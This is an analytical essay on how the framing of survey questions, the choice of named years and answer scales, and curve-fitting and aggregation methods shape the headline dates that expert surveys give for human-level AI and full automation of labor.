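Naming a point in time clearly doesn't generally make people put events later. Default to doubt could still hold for AI, because everyone accepts that they will die, whereas some AI researchers may not accept that machines will ever do every task. A single best guess of one's age at death is also not quite the same as a 50% date. But anyone who relies on default to doubt has to explain why AI would be different, and it isn't enough to say that fixed-years questions contain claims.

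### Answers worked out on the spot

Many respondents may have no belief about when HLMI will arrive until they are asked, whereas the explanations so far all assume an existing belief that one or both forms distort. Payne and colleagues describe people's estimates of their life expectancy as "constructed at the time of judgment". Most people have no ready estimate of their probability of being alive at 85. When asked for one, they work it out from whatever comes to mind, and the wording of the question affects what comes to mind. A researcher who has never wondered when surgery or truck driving will be automated, let alone every occupation, is probably in the same position.

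Survey researchers have found that people sometimes give numbers they don't believe. In one wave of a large American study of ageing that Comerford discusses, 23% of respondents gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75. When interviewers asked these people whether they really thought they were as likely to die before that age as to reach it, 63% said no. Many people seem to use 50% to mean that they have no idea. Some ESPAI respondents may do this too, but it wouldn't explain why the fixed-years answers for 10 and 20 years were too low, because it would pull them up toward 50%.

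In a note on how to describe the spread of answers in the ESPAI, Adamczewski raises the possibility that experts' beliefs are unsettled. Adamczewski says the answers depend so much on the wording that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. Adamczewski still thinks researchers should combine the answers, as long as they also publish them separately, because nobody could use the results otherwise.

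Grace discusses a larger effect, on estimates of the risk of human extinction. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues first told people the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These people gave answers nearly a million times lower than people asked in the usual way. Grace is not convinced that this undermines the ESPAI, because the effect has turned up only once, as far as Grace knows, and the lower answers aren't obviously better. If a little reflection cut people's estimates that much, researchers who had thought hard about AI's effects on society should give much lower figures than their colleagues, but in the ESPAI they give similar or slightly higher ones.

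Grace concedes the main point. The FAQ's list of the survey's most serious weaknesses begins with the inconsistency of experts' predictions across wordings. But Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision. On this view the answers are rough estimates, and using several wordings avoids depending too much on any one of them. Some results also change little with the wording. In 2023 the median answer to each of three differently worded questions about extinction was 5% or 10%, although people's liking for round numbers may partly explain the agreement.

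The life-expectancy research gives this defence some support. People's stated chances of living to 75 depend heavily on the wording, but Comerford and Robinson note that they still help predict who dies. Comerford improved such predictions by correcting for the way people use the percentage scale, which raised the score on a standard measure of model fit from under 3% to over 6%. That is still low, but it shows that an answer someone makes up on the spot can contain information. This is harder to apply to AI, because people know a good deal about their own health and how long their parents lived. It is much less clear that publishing a machine learning paper gives someone comparable knowledge about the year in which machines will be able to do everything.

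Averaging the answers to the two wordings cancels errors only if one wording makes people's dates too early and the other makes them too late. If both make dates too early, or both too late, the average will be off in the same direction.

The idea that people have no settled belief explains why wording can affect their answers so much, but not which form of the question will give later dates. It also predicts that the gap should be smaller among people who have thought about the question before. The ESPAI team could check this with existing data, because the survey asks respondents how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

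### Which explanation fits best

The table shows how each explanation expects the fixed-years answers for HLMI to compare with those implied by the other form.

| Explanation | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What the 2023 survey found* | *lower* | *lower* | *lower* |
| Default to doubt | lower | lower | lower |
| Anchoring on the present when supplying a date | lower | lower | lower |
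| Anchoring on even odds | higher | same | lower |
| Ranges too narrow when supplying a date | higher | same | lower |
| Selective recall of reasons for arrival | higher | higher | higher |
| No settled belief | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

Default to doubt probably fits best, but only in the mild form that also affects optimists, and the life-expectancy studies are evidence against it as a general rule. Anchoring ranks second because it fits only in a version that an analyst would be unlikely to choose without knowing the results. The difference between producing and judging a range ranks last for HLMI, although good experiments support it. Many respondents very likely also lack settled beliefs, which is compatible with the other explanations and would make any of those effects larger.

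A split-sample experiment could separate default to doubt from anchoring by reversing the fixed-years question, as Payne and colleagues did with living and dying. Half of the respondents would give the chance that HLMI will exist within 20 years, and the other half would give the chance that it will not. If people doubt whatever claim they read, the second group will give non-arrival a low probability, and the implied chance of arrival will be well above the 30% that researchers gave in 2023. If people anchor on the named year or the present, the reversal should make little difference, because the years are the same. If AI researchers respond like the people in the life-expectancy studies, reading about non-arrival will make it seem more likely and the implied chance of HLMI will fall below 30%, which would rule out default to doubt.

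## Does it matter which years are named or offered?

The choice of years probably affects the answers, but the AI surveys described so far can't show by how much. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask randomly chosen groups about different years, say 2035 for some and 2055 for others. The split-sample experiments in those surveys randomised the form of the question instead. In the 2023 ESPAI, everyone who answered the fixed-years question about HLMI saw the same three years. The reasons to expect an effect therefore come from arithmetic and from experiments on other topics. The AI surveys do show that answers about some of the named years contained very little information.

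### Neglecting the horizon

An event is more likely to happen within a long period than within a short one, but forecasters sometimes give nearly the same probability for both. In an experiment described in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), some forecasters estimated the probability that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others estimated the probability that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

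Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would neglect the period. He expected them to answer an easier question instead, namely whether the arguments for the regime's fall were stronger than the arguments against it. That question doesn't mention a period, so they would give the same answer for three months and for six.

How far apart the two answers should be depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk stays constant, which is the simplest assumption, a 40% chance of falling within three months means a 60% chance of surviving three months and a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of surviving six, so the six-month answer should have been 64%. To defend 41%, a forecaster would have to think that a regime that had survived the first three months had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Under the same constant risk, the superforecasters' 15% for three months implies about 28% for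 six, which is close to their answer of 24%.

The same arithmetic shows what could happen with AI. If the chance that AGI arrives in any given year is always h, provided it hasn't arrived already, then the chance that it arrives within n years is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The end of 2035 is 9 years after the end of 2026, and the end of 2055 is 29 years after it. Suppose a group gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2035. Then h is about 3.9% a year, the 50% date is 2044, and the chance by the end of 2055 is about 68%. Now suppose a similar group, asked only about the end of 2055, also says 30%. For this group, h is about 1.2% a year and the 50% date is 2083, 39 years later than the first group's.

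The gap would be smaller if people took some account of the horizon. If the second group answered 49%, halfway between 30% and 68%, its 50% date would be 2056, still 12 years later than the first group's.

A constant yearly chance is a convenient assumption, but few people who think about AI would say it matches what they expect. Someone who believes that AGI will either come out of the current wave of investment or not arrive for a very long time could reasonably say 30% for 2035 and 35% for 2055. Similar answers for years far apart are therefore a reason to suspect neglect, but they don't prove it.

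The ESPAI's respondents took the length of the horizon into account when they saw several years side by side. Their median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%. At a constant yearly chance, that implies 51% within 40 years, which is almost exactly what they said. Their answers rose faster than this between 10 and 20 years, because their 10% for 10 years would imply only 19% for 20 years at a constant yearly chance.

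This is consistent with the Assad experiment, where each forecaster saw only one period. ESPAI respondents saw both 20 and 40 years, so they could hardly miss that one was longer. Neglect is mainly a danger when a survey names a single year, as the CFR survey did when it asked about a treaty by 2035, or when a reader compares two surveys that each named a different year.

### The other years in the question

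When people see several years together, they may judge each year by its place among the rest. Psychologists call this a range effect. In a 1985 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a list that ended with "more than two and a half hours". The other group's list started with "up to two and a half hours" and divided longer times into several options. About 16% of the first group said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38% of the second. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was typical and placed themselves near it.

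Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years might similarly read them as "soon", "later" and "a long way off", and spread their three answers across the probability scale to match. Their answer for 40 years would then depend partly on 40 being the longest of the three periods.

The ESPAI mistakenly asked about HLMI in 40 years instead of 50, which suggests a way to estimate the size of this effect. In 2023, the median answer for 40 years was 50%. If respondents went purely by position, they would also have said 50% for 50 years, and the median chance would have reached 50% ten years later. If they went purely by the length of time, the constant yearly chance that fits their 20-year answer gives 59% within 50 years. The mistake could therefore have shifted the results by at most about nine percentage points or ten years. Nobody answered about HLMI in 50 years, so we can't tell which assumption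 is closer to the truth.

The FAOL question's last year was 50 years away, ten years later than the HLMI question's, but this can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Both questions also named 10 and 20 years, and the medians were already far apart there. Within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The later last year would have had to lower the 20-year answer by 28 points to explain that difference.

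Adamczewski points to other differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI questions told people to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, which should make HLMI look somewhat nearer. The FAOL question came after several questions about particular occupations, so those earlier questions may have changed the answers to it (an order effect). FAOL can't come before surgery can be automated, so a respondent who has just given a distant date for surgeons has ruled out an early date for FAOL. They might not have noticed this if the survey had begun with FAOL.

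The order of the years could matter in a similar way. A respondent who starts with the nearest year and gives it too high a probability has to give at least that probability for every later year, because the probability that something has happened can't fall over time. If the survey began with the most distant year, a first answer that was too low would force the answers for earlier years to be too low as well. The closest evidence, from the research on life expectancy, suggests that this effect is small, since it made no difference whether people began with age 55, 65 or 75. But most people have a rough idea of how long people live, so the order may still affect answers about AI.

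### Years that are too late or too early

A named year is useful when people with different beliefs give different answers for it. The table shows the answers people with different 50% dates would give if they assumed a constant yearly chance from the end of 2026. Dates refer to the end of each year.

| Person's 50% date | Chance by 2028 | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
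| 2028 | 50% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2030 | 29% | 79% | 99% |
| 2040 | 9% | 36% | 76% |
| 2050 | 6% | 23% | 57% |

The years 2035 and 2055 are both too late to distinguish someone whose 50% date is 2028 from someone with an even earlier date, because both people would give practically the same answers, close to 100%. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect. Rounding makes it worse. Most people answer in multiples of 5 or 10, so the difference between 96% and 99% would often disappear.

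Some people do have such early dates. The AI Futures Project is the research group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI takeoff. In its *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his 50% date for an automated coder, meaning AI that can take over a project's coding work, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

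The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with them about AI researchers. Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. This disagreement affects what governments and companies should do next year. A question about 2035 would hide it, because everyone involved would presumably answer close to 100%, barring a deliberate slowdown.

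They are unusual even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes most of the AI safety community as expecting extreme risks within a few years, not a few months, which still makes 2035 late for most of that community.

The same two years work well for other forecasters. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Someone with that median could give any probability up to 50% for 2035 and any probability from 50% upward for 2055, so both answers would show how widely they spread their expectations. Under the constant-chance assumption, the answers would be 36% and 76%.

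A late year can still provide some information about someone who expects AGI soon. Suppose they see a 10% chance that governments will halt AI development for good. They will answer about 90% for both 2035 and 2055, and the missing 10% measures that doubt. But these answers don't show whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2031, which is usually what the survey is meant to find out.

The 2023 ESPAI contains an example of a ceiling. One question asked how likely it was that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople within 10, 20 and 50 years, or by 2033, 2043 and 2073. Adamczewski reports that the median answer for 2073 was 90%, and that more than a quarter of respondents said 100%. A person who said 100% might have expected the change in 2030 or in 2065. The answers for 2043 were much more informative because the middle half ranged from 30% to 90%, showing differences between people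 whose answers for 2073 would have looked alike.

Full automation of labor had the opposite problem, a floor effect. At least half of the respondents gave it a 0% chance within 10 years, which could mean they expected it in 60 years, 600 years or never.

Any future year is too late for a respondent who thinks AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to a Romanian report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the researchers said that such a system already exists. In a fixed-years question with the same definition, those respondents would have to give a 100% chance of AGI by 2028, by 2035 and by 2055.

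When opinion is very divided, one year can be too late for some respondents and too early for others. Adamczewski fitted curves to the 2023 FAOL answers and looked at the spread of probabilities they gave for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, most of the probabilities were very low, with a minority of high ones. For 2080 and 2100, they formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. Answers to a question about 2080 would have shown how many people were in each cluster, but very little about when the people in either one expected FAOL to happen.

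### Lists of dates and brackets

In some surveys, people choose from a list of dates or divide their probability among several periods, and the choice of dates or periods can affect their answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied this effect in a 2005 paper on how experts assess probabilities. When people divide 100% among a set of options, they tend to start by giving every option an equal share, and then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one option into two therefore raises the total that people give to it. This is called partition dependence.

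A simple formula captures the idea. If a fraction w of the answer comes from the equal shares and the rest from the person's own belief, then

stated chance = (1 − w) × belief + w × (options that fit ÷ all options).

Suppose someone believes AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. One survey offers four periods: up to 2030, 2031 to 2040, 2041 to 2050, and after 2050 or never. Three of the four periods end by 2050, so their equal shares add up to 75%. Another survey offers up to 2050, 2051 to 2075, 2076 to 2100, and after 2100 or never. Only the first of these ends by 2050, and its equal share is 25%. If w were one half, a number chosen only for illustration, the person would appear to give AGI by 2050 a 62.5% chance in the first survey and a 37.5% chance in the second.

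An ordinary fixed-years question can be seen as having two options, before the named year and after it. Giving each option an equal share would pull answers toward 50% whatever the year, making them less sensitive to the horizon. But the 2023 HLMI answers show little sign of this pull, which also counts against the explanation that people anchor on even odds.

Choosing a single date from a list is a different task, and the risk is closer to what happened with the television question. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a late 2025 post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, readers chose one of 21 unevenly spaced positions to give their 50% date for AI that could do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do. The positions were every year from 2026 to 2030, then 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100, 2125, 2150, 2200, 2300, "later" and "never". The middle position was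 2050. If the scale had run from 2026 to 2300 in equal steps, the middle would have been 2163.

The median answer was 2035, the seventh position from the left, so most voters didn't settle in the middle. The middle may still have drawn some of them towards later years. One commenter, who claimed no expertise, thought that 25 years seemed about right, which from 2025 is exactly 2050. That may be a coincidence. The poll's design made such a pull more likely than usual, because voters couldn't tell which year a position stood for without looking it up in the list, and one of them complained about this. The software didn't make the positions any clearer, since it described a vote for the fourth one, which meant 2029, as "70% 2026".

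A list also limits how precise the result can be. The poll's author thought the median of 2035 would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale, but the poll didn't offer 2033 or 2034. The median for a second question, about the singularity, was 2038.5, which nobody could have chosen because it lies halfway between two neighbouring options, 2037 and 2040.

Another commenter found it impossible to choose a 50% date from a range of 275 years. This person used a random number generator, got 2158 and then 2083, and could see no reason to prefer either. Yet the same commenter was willing to say that AGI had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Some people can evidently give a probability for a nearby year even when they have no 50% date to report. If a survey offers them only a list of dates, they will either leave the question blank or guess.

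The Cybernews survey used brackets that were narrow for the near future and wider for later dates. Some respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, according to Playtech. Together, these three groups make up 66% of respondents. People who see so many near options may assume that near dates are the normal ones. It's unclear whether the survey would have drawn fewer such answers if its first bracket had been "within ten years". Comparing it with other surveys wouldn't settle this, because they defined AGI differently and asked different people.

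The same problem can arise when the options aren't dates. In 2025, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked what share of its panelists would pick each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average the experts predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. An EA Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slow scenario contained a great deal of progress, with AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. There was no option for AI that stagnates or improves only a little, and the post suggests that this may have pushed the answers toward faster progress.

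One of the researchers behind LEAP replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower. The researcher added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that a few respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. This is a fair defence of what the options meant, but partition dependence affects how people spread their answers even when they understand the options. If it applies here, adding a fourth scenario with almost no progress would raise the combined share for slow and slower, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. As the critic points out, you can't tell how large such a bias is from one version of a question. The LEAP researcher said that the panel was running its own tests of framing.

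### Open ends and "never"

The last date on a scale matters most to people who think AGI may come very late or not at all. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters answer date questions by shaping a probability curve over a range the question's writer has chosen. The writer can close the range or leave an end open, which lets forecasters put some of their probability beyond that end.

Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100 has to fit 100% into the range if it closes at 2100. Scaling their answers up in proportion turns the 50% for 2050 into 62.5%, and their 50% date moves earlier, to the year by which they actually give AGI a 40% chance. An open-ended range avoids this because the remaining 20% can go after 2100, but it doesn't show how much of that 20% is for later dates such as 2150 and how much is for never.

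In its spring 2026 LEAP round, the Forecasting Research Institute allowed for the answer "never" by splitting the question in two. Respondents first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which the survey defined as a commercially available system that met two criteria. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. Most experts thought it would, and their median year was 2050.

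This cleanly separates whether AGI will arrive from when, but the year is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. If an expert gives that an 80% chance and names 2050 as the midpoint of the dates they consider possible, their chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The year by which they give AGI a 50% chance is therefore later than 2050. The year they name is also when the panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system is built.

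When a survey offers "never" as one item in a list, it counts only the people who think "never" is the best single answer. In the Cybernews survey, only 3.9% of researchers said that AGI could not be achieved. The 2024 survey about subjective experience in AI asked researchers for probabilities instead, and the median chance they gave that it would never exist was 10%. Someone who sees a 10% chance of "never" won't choose it from a list if another answer seems more likely, so few people may choose "never" even when there is considerable doubt.

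### Percentages and odds

Karger and colleagues found the most dramatic effect of an answer scale in their 2023 study of extinction risk for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", according to the EA Forum post on LEAP.

Besides getting a different format, the second group first saw the odds of some rare events, so that comparison can't show whether the format or the examples were responsible. Both could plausibly have contributed. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, and someone who wants to say one in a million has to type 0.0001%. A list of rare events makes very small numbers seem ordinary.

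The LEAP researcher who replied to the post regards this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities, not as an example of how much wording matters in general. That seems right for most timeline questions. A change of format can't shift an answer of 30% as much, since "3 in 10" is just as easy to say and understand. The answers most at risk are those near zero, such as the median of 2% for FAOL within 20 years, or the commenter's 1 in 10,000 for AGI by 2035.

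Even there, the damage to a 50% date would usually be limited. If the yearly chance is constant from the end of 2026, a 1% chance by the end of 2035 puts the 50% date about 620 years away, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 puts it more than 60,000 years away. From either answer, a reader learns only that the person doesn't expect AGI any time soon. The difference would matter much more for estimating the risk of a very early arrival, because a government might reasonably prepare for a 1% chance and ignore a chance of 1 in 10,000.

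## How do the named years shape the headline date worked out from the answers?

People who answer the ESPAI's fixed-years questions give probabilities for three named years, and analysts work out a 50% date from those answers. The named years therefore determine which parts of each person's probability curve the analysts have to fill in. In 2023, the latest year named for HLMI was close to the typical respondent's 50% date. But the latest year named for FAOL was well before its typical 50% date, so the fixed-years date for FAOL depends heavily on the shape of the curve the analysts chose.

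### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplies three pairs, each consisting of a number of years and a probability. Someone in the fixed-years group whose answers matched the 2023 medians for HLMI would supply (10 years, 10%), (20 years, 30%) and (40 years, 50%). Pairs from the fixed-probabilities group have the same form, and the analysts treat both groups' pairs the same way from then on.

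The analysts first discard unusable answers, such as incomplete ones and those in which the probability falls over time. In the journal version of their 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues list exclusions that total at most 1,356 of 17,793 sets of three answers, or under 8%.

They then fit a gamma curve to each remaining set. If t is the number of years after the survey, the curve is

F(t) = (1 ÷ Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ.

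The curve has two adjustable numbers. The scale, θ, stretches it over more or less time, and the shape, k, controls how slowly it starts. The yearly chance of arrival is constant when k is 1, but starts near zero and rises when k is above 1. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach exactly 100%, so no gamma curve can represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

For each respondent, the analysts choose k and θ by least squares. That is, they look for the values that make this sum as small as possible, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ the matching numbers of years:

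[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]².

Next they average all the curves. With N respondents, the aggregate curve is

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N,

and the headline date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues set out this procedure for the 2016 round and used it again for 2022 and 2023.

The headline date is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, which can be far from the average of their own 50% dates. Suppose three respondents each assume a constant yearly chance, and their 50% dates are 5, 20 and 200 years away. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about 20 years, but the average of their dates is 75 years.

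Adamczewski explains that analysts need full curves, not just the raw answers, to compare survey rounds at a single date, because the fixed-years form refers to different calendar years in every round. They also need curves to combine the two forms, because one group of respondents gives probabilities and the other gives years.

Changes in how the answers are processed can move the headline date slightly, even when the answers stay the same. AI Impacts first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059. According to Grace and colleagues, small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Portfolio still gives 2059 in its list of past results.

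### Three answers and a curve with two parameters

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points but usually not through three. This is easiest to see with the Weibull curve, a simpler relative of the gamma:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s is the scale and k is again the shape. Rearranging the formula and taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(1 − F)) = k ln t − k ln s,

which is a straight line if we plot the left-hand side against ln t. Two points fix a straight line, and a third point lies on it only by luck.

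In the 2023 survey, the median fixed-years answers for HLMI were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. On a Weibull curve, ln(−ln(1 − p)), where p is the probability, rises by the same amount each time the number of years doubles. For these answers, it rises by 1.22 between 10 and 20 years (from −2.25 to −1.03) but by only 0.66 between 20 and 40 (from −1.03 to −0.37). Any Weibull curve therefore misses at least one of the three answers, and the headline date depends on which one it misses.

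| Answers used | Shape (k) | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years on the fitted curve | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 years | 1.76 | 10%, 30%, 70% | 29 years |
| 20 and 40 years | 0.96 | 17%, 30%, 50% | 40 years |
| 10 and 40 years | 1.36 | 10%, 24%, 50% | 40 years |
| All three, by least squares | 1.19 | 13%, 27%, 51% | 39 years |

If the survey had asked only about 10 and 20 years, the same beliefs would have produced a 50% date 11 years earlier. The curve through those two answers rises steeply because the answers tripled between 10 and 20 years, and nothing in them shows that the rise would slow down. Dropping the 10-year or the 20-year answer instead of the 40-year one makes almost no difference. The 40-year answer matters so much because it was 50%, so any curve that passes through it reaches 50% at 40 years.

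This example treats the medians as if they were one person's answers, but the ESPAI team fits a curve to each respondent's answers. About half of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a chance of 50% or less within 40 years. For most of those people, the 50% date is later than the last named year, so the analysts have to extrapolate even for HLMI.

Averaging across people limits how much the gamma curves distort the headline date. The fixed-years group's mean answers, which Adamczewski reports alongside the medians, were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% after about 35 years. The published date for this group is 34 years away, so the gamma curves made very little difference to it. The mean answers also explain why the published date is closer than the medians suggest, which is 40 years away.

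### Beyond the last named year

For FAOL, the fixed-years medians were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Neither a Weibull nor a gamma curve can give exactly 0% at 10 years and a higher probability later. Fitting a Weibull curve to the other two medians gives a shape parameter of 1.80 and a 50% date about 142 years away, nearly a century past the last year the survey asked about.

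Small differences in the answers greatly change a date this far out. In the table, the 50-year answer stays at 10% and the 20-year answer changes by one percentage point.

| Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 104 years |
| 2% | 10% | 142 years |
| 3% | 10% | 201 years |

A higher chance within 20 years makes the 50% date later because, with more of the 10% already built up by year 20, the curve rises more slowly between years 20 and 50, and the formula continues that slower rise. Few people can tell 2% from 3% when they think about the automation of every occupation, so we can't learn much about their beliefs from a date that moves by 59 years between the two.

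The choice of curve also affects the result. A gamma curve through the same two answers (2% and 10%) gives about 159 years instead of 142, and a constant yearly chance that matches only the 50-year answer gives about 329.

The published FAOL date is 2116, 93 years after the 2023 survey. It is better supported than the Weibull example because half of the respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities form and named their own dates, with a median of 70 years for a 50% chance. The other half were not asked about any date after 2073, and their extrapolated curves get equal weight in the average.

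The effect of the named years isn't visible when the headline date is cited outside the original paper. Sarma and colleagues report in their summary that the FAOL estimate moved from 2164 to 2116 in a year, presenting it like any other measurement. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption.

### Changing the curve

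Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to find out how much the analysts' choices affect the results. One problem was that they measured fit by least squares, which treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale, although a miss near 0% or 100% is a much bigger change of opinion.

In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave FAOL or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%. The curve's odds were roughly 7,000 to 1, which is 777 times the respondent's odds of 9 to 1. Least squares penalizes this miss about as much as it penalizes a curve that gives 60% when the respondent said 50%.

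Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))].

The log loss for each answer is smallest when the curve matches the respondent's probability, and it grows very quickly as the curve approaches 0% or 100% if the respondent's probability does not. By this measure, a curve that gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90% is more than 25 times as bad as one that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. Least squares had fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma curves with the log loss, the worst mismatches disappeared.

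Even with the log loss, a gamma curve can't match three arbitrary answers. Adamczewski also points out that the ESPAI team never explained why it chose the gamma. The alternative was a set of "flexible" curves that Adamczewski had developed commercially and that pass smoothly through all three points. The full method is proprietary, but the fitted curves for the ESPAI are public.

Using log loss, the flexible curves, the Weibull or a generalised version of the gamma made almost no difference to the aggregate curve. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small. Part of the reason may be that in the fixed-probabilities examples, the badly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% answer. Those errors would distort a person's whole curve but barely change their 50% date.

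This is consistent with the Weibull example, where the date for HLMI moved by a decade, because Adamczewski kept every answer and changed the curve, whereas the example kept the curve and removed an answer. With only the 10- and 20-year answers, a gamma curve gives a 50% date of about 30 years and a Weibull gives 29, so changing the curve moves the date by one year. Adding the 40-year answer moves it by about ten. The choice of curve starts to matter when the 50% date is far beyond the last named year, as the 17-year difference for FAOL shows. In the full aggregate, the respondents who named their own dates probably reduce that difference.

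### Mean or median

The headline date depends much more on how the analysts combine people's curves than on how they draw each one. They can combine the curves vertically, by averaging everyone's probabilities for a given year, or horizontally, by averaging everyone's years for a given probability.

A few enormous answers make the mean number of years useless for the ESPAI. In 2023 the mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, compared with a median of 20. For FAOL the mean was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70. The HLMI mean must reflect a few very large numbers that respondents typed in. The FAOL mean comes mostly from the 100 million years that the team substituted for answers such as "never". For the 2022 survey, the team had instead used the latest year any other respondent gave. The choice of stand-in barely affects the published results, because they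 average probabilities, and either stand-in gives such a respondent a probability close to 0% for all the years of interest.

Using the mean instead of the median can change whether two groups seem to disagree. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, the median 50% date was 2040 among participants in the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most cited AI authors, but the mean dates were 2073 and 2072.

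The ESPAI team takes the mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski takes the median, which has the advantage of giving the same result vertically and horizontally. The three imaginary respondents from earlier, with 50% dates of 5, 20 and 200 years, illustrate the difference between the two methods.

| Method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three curves | 4 years | 20 years | 150 years |
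| Median of the three curves | 6 years | 20 years | 46 years |

The optimist raises the early part of the mean curve, and the pessimist lowers the late part. The median follows the person in the middle. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four single occupations, with the median curve starting below the mean and later overtaking it.

For FAOL, pessimistic answers keep the mean probability down for centuries. By 2200 the median is higher than the mean. By 2500 most of the fitted curves are close to 100%, but a large minority are still very low, which keeps the mean well below 100%. Nobody in the fixed-years group was asked about either year.

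Adamczewski's recommended version uses flexible curves and the median. It also pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, which is a separate and more disputed choice. The table compares this version with the earlier method.

| Event | Curve | How the curves are combined | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
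| HLMI and FAOL pooled | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years before the published 2116. Pooling can account for the 50% date of 2073, which lies between the separate HLMI and FAOL dates. It can't account for the 80% date of 2103, because averaging the HLMI and FAOL curves would give an 80% date between 2110 and 2843. Using the median must be the main reason the 80% date is earlier, since the flexible curves had so little effect.

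It isn't clear that the median is better than the mean. Adamczewski rates the effect of using the median on the results as high, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. When most answers are near either 0% or 100%, the median can jump from one group to the other within a few years, which makes the respondents as a whole look much more certain about the timing than they are. The mean rises slowly through middle values that hardly any respondents gave, which makes disagreement between people look like shared uncertainty.

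Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which researchers often recommend for combining forecasts because it gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. However, a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the result, and the ESPAI has many of both.

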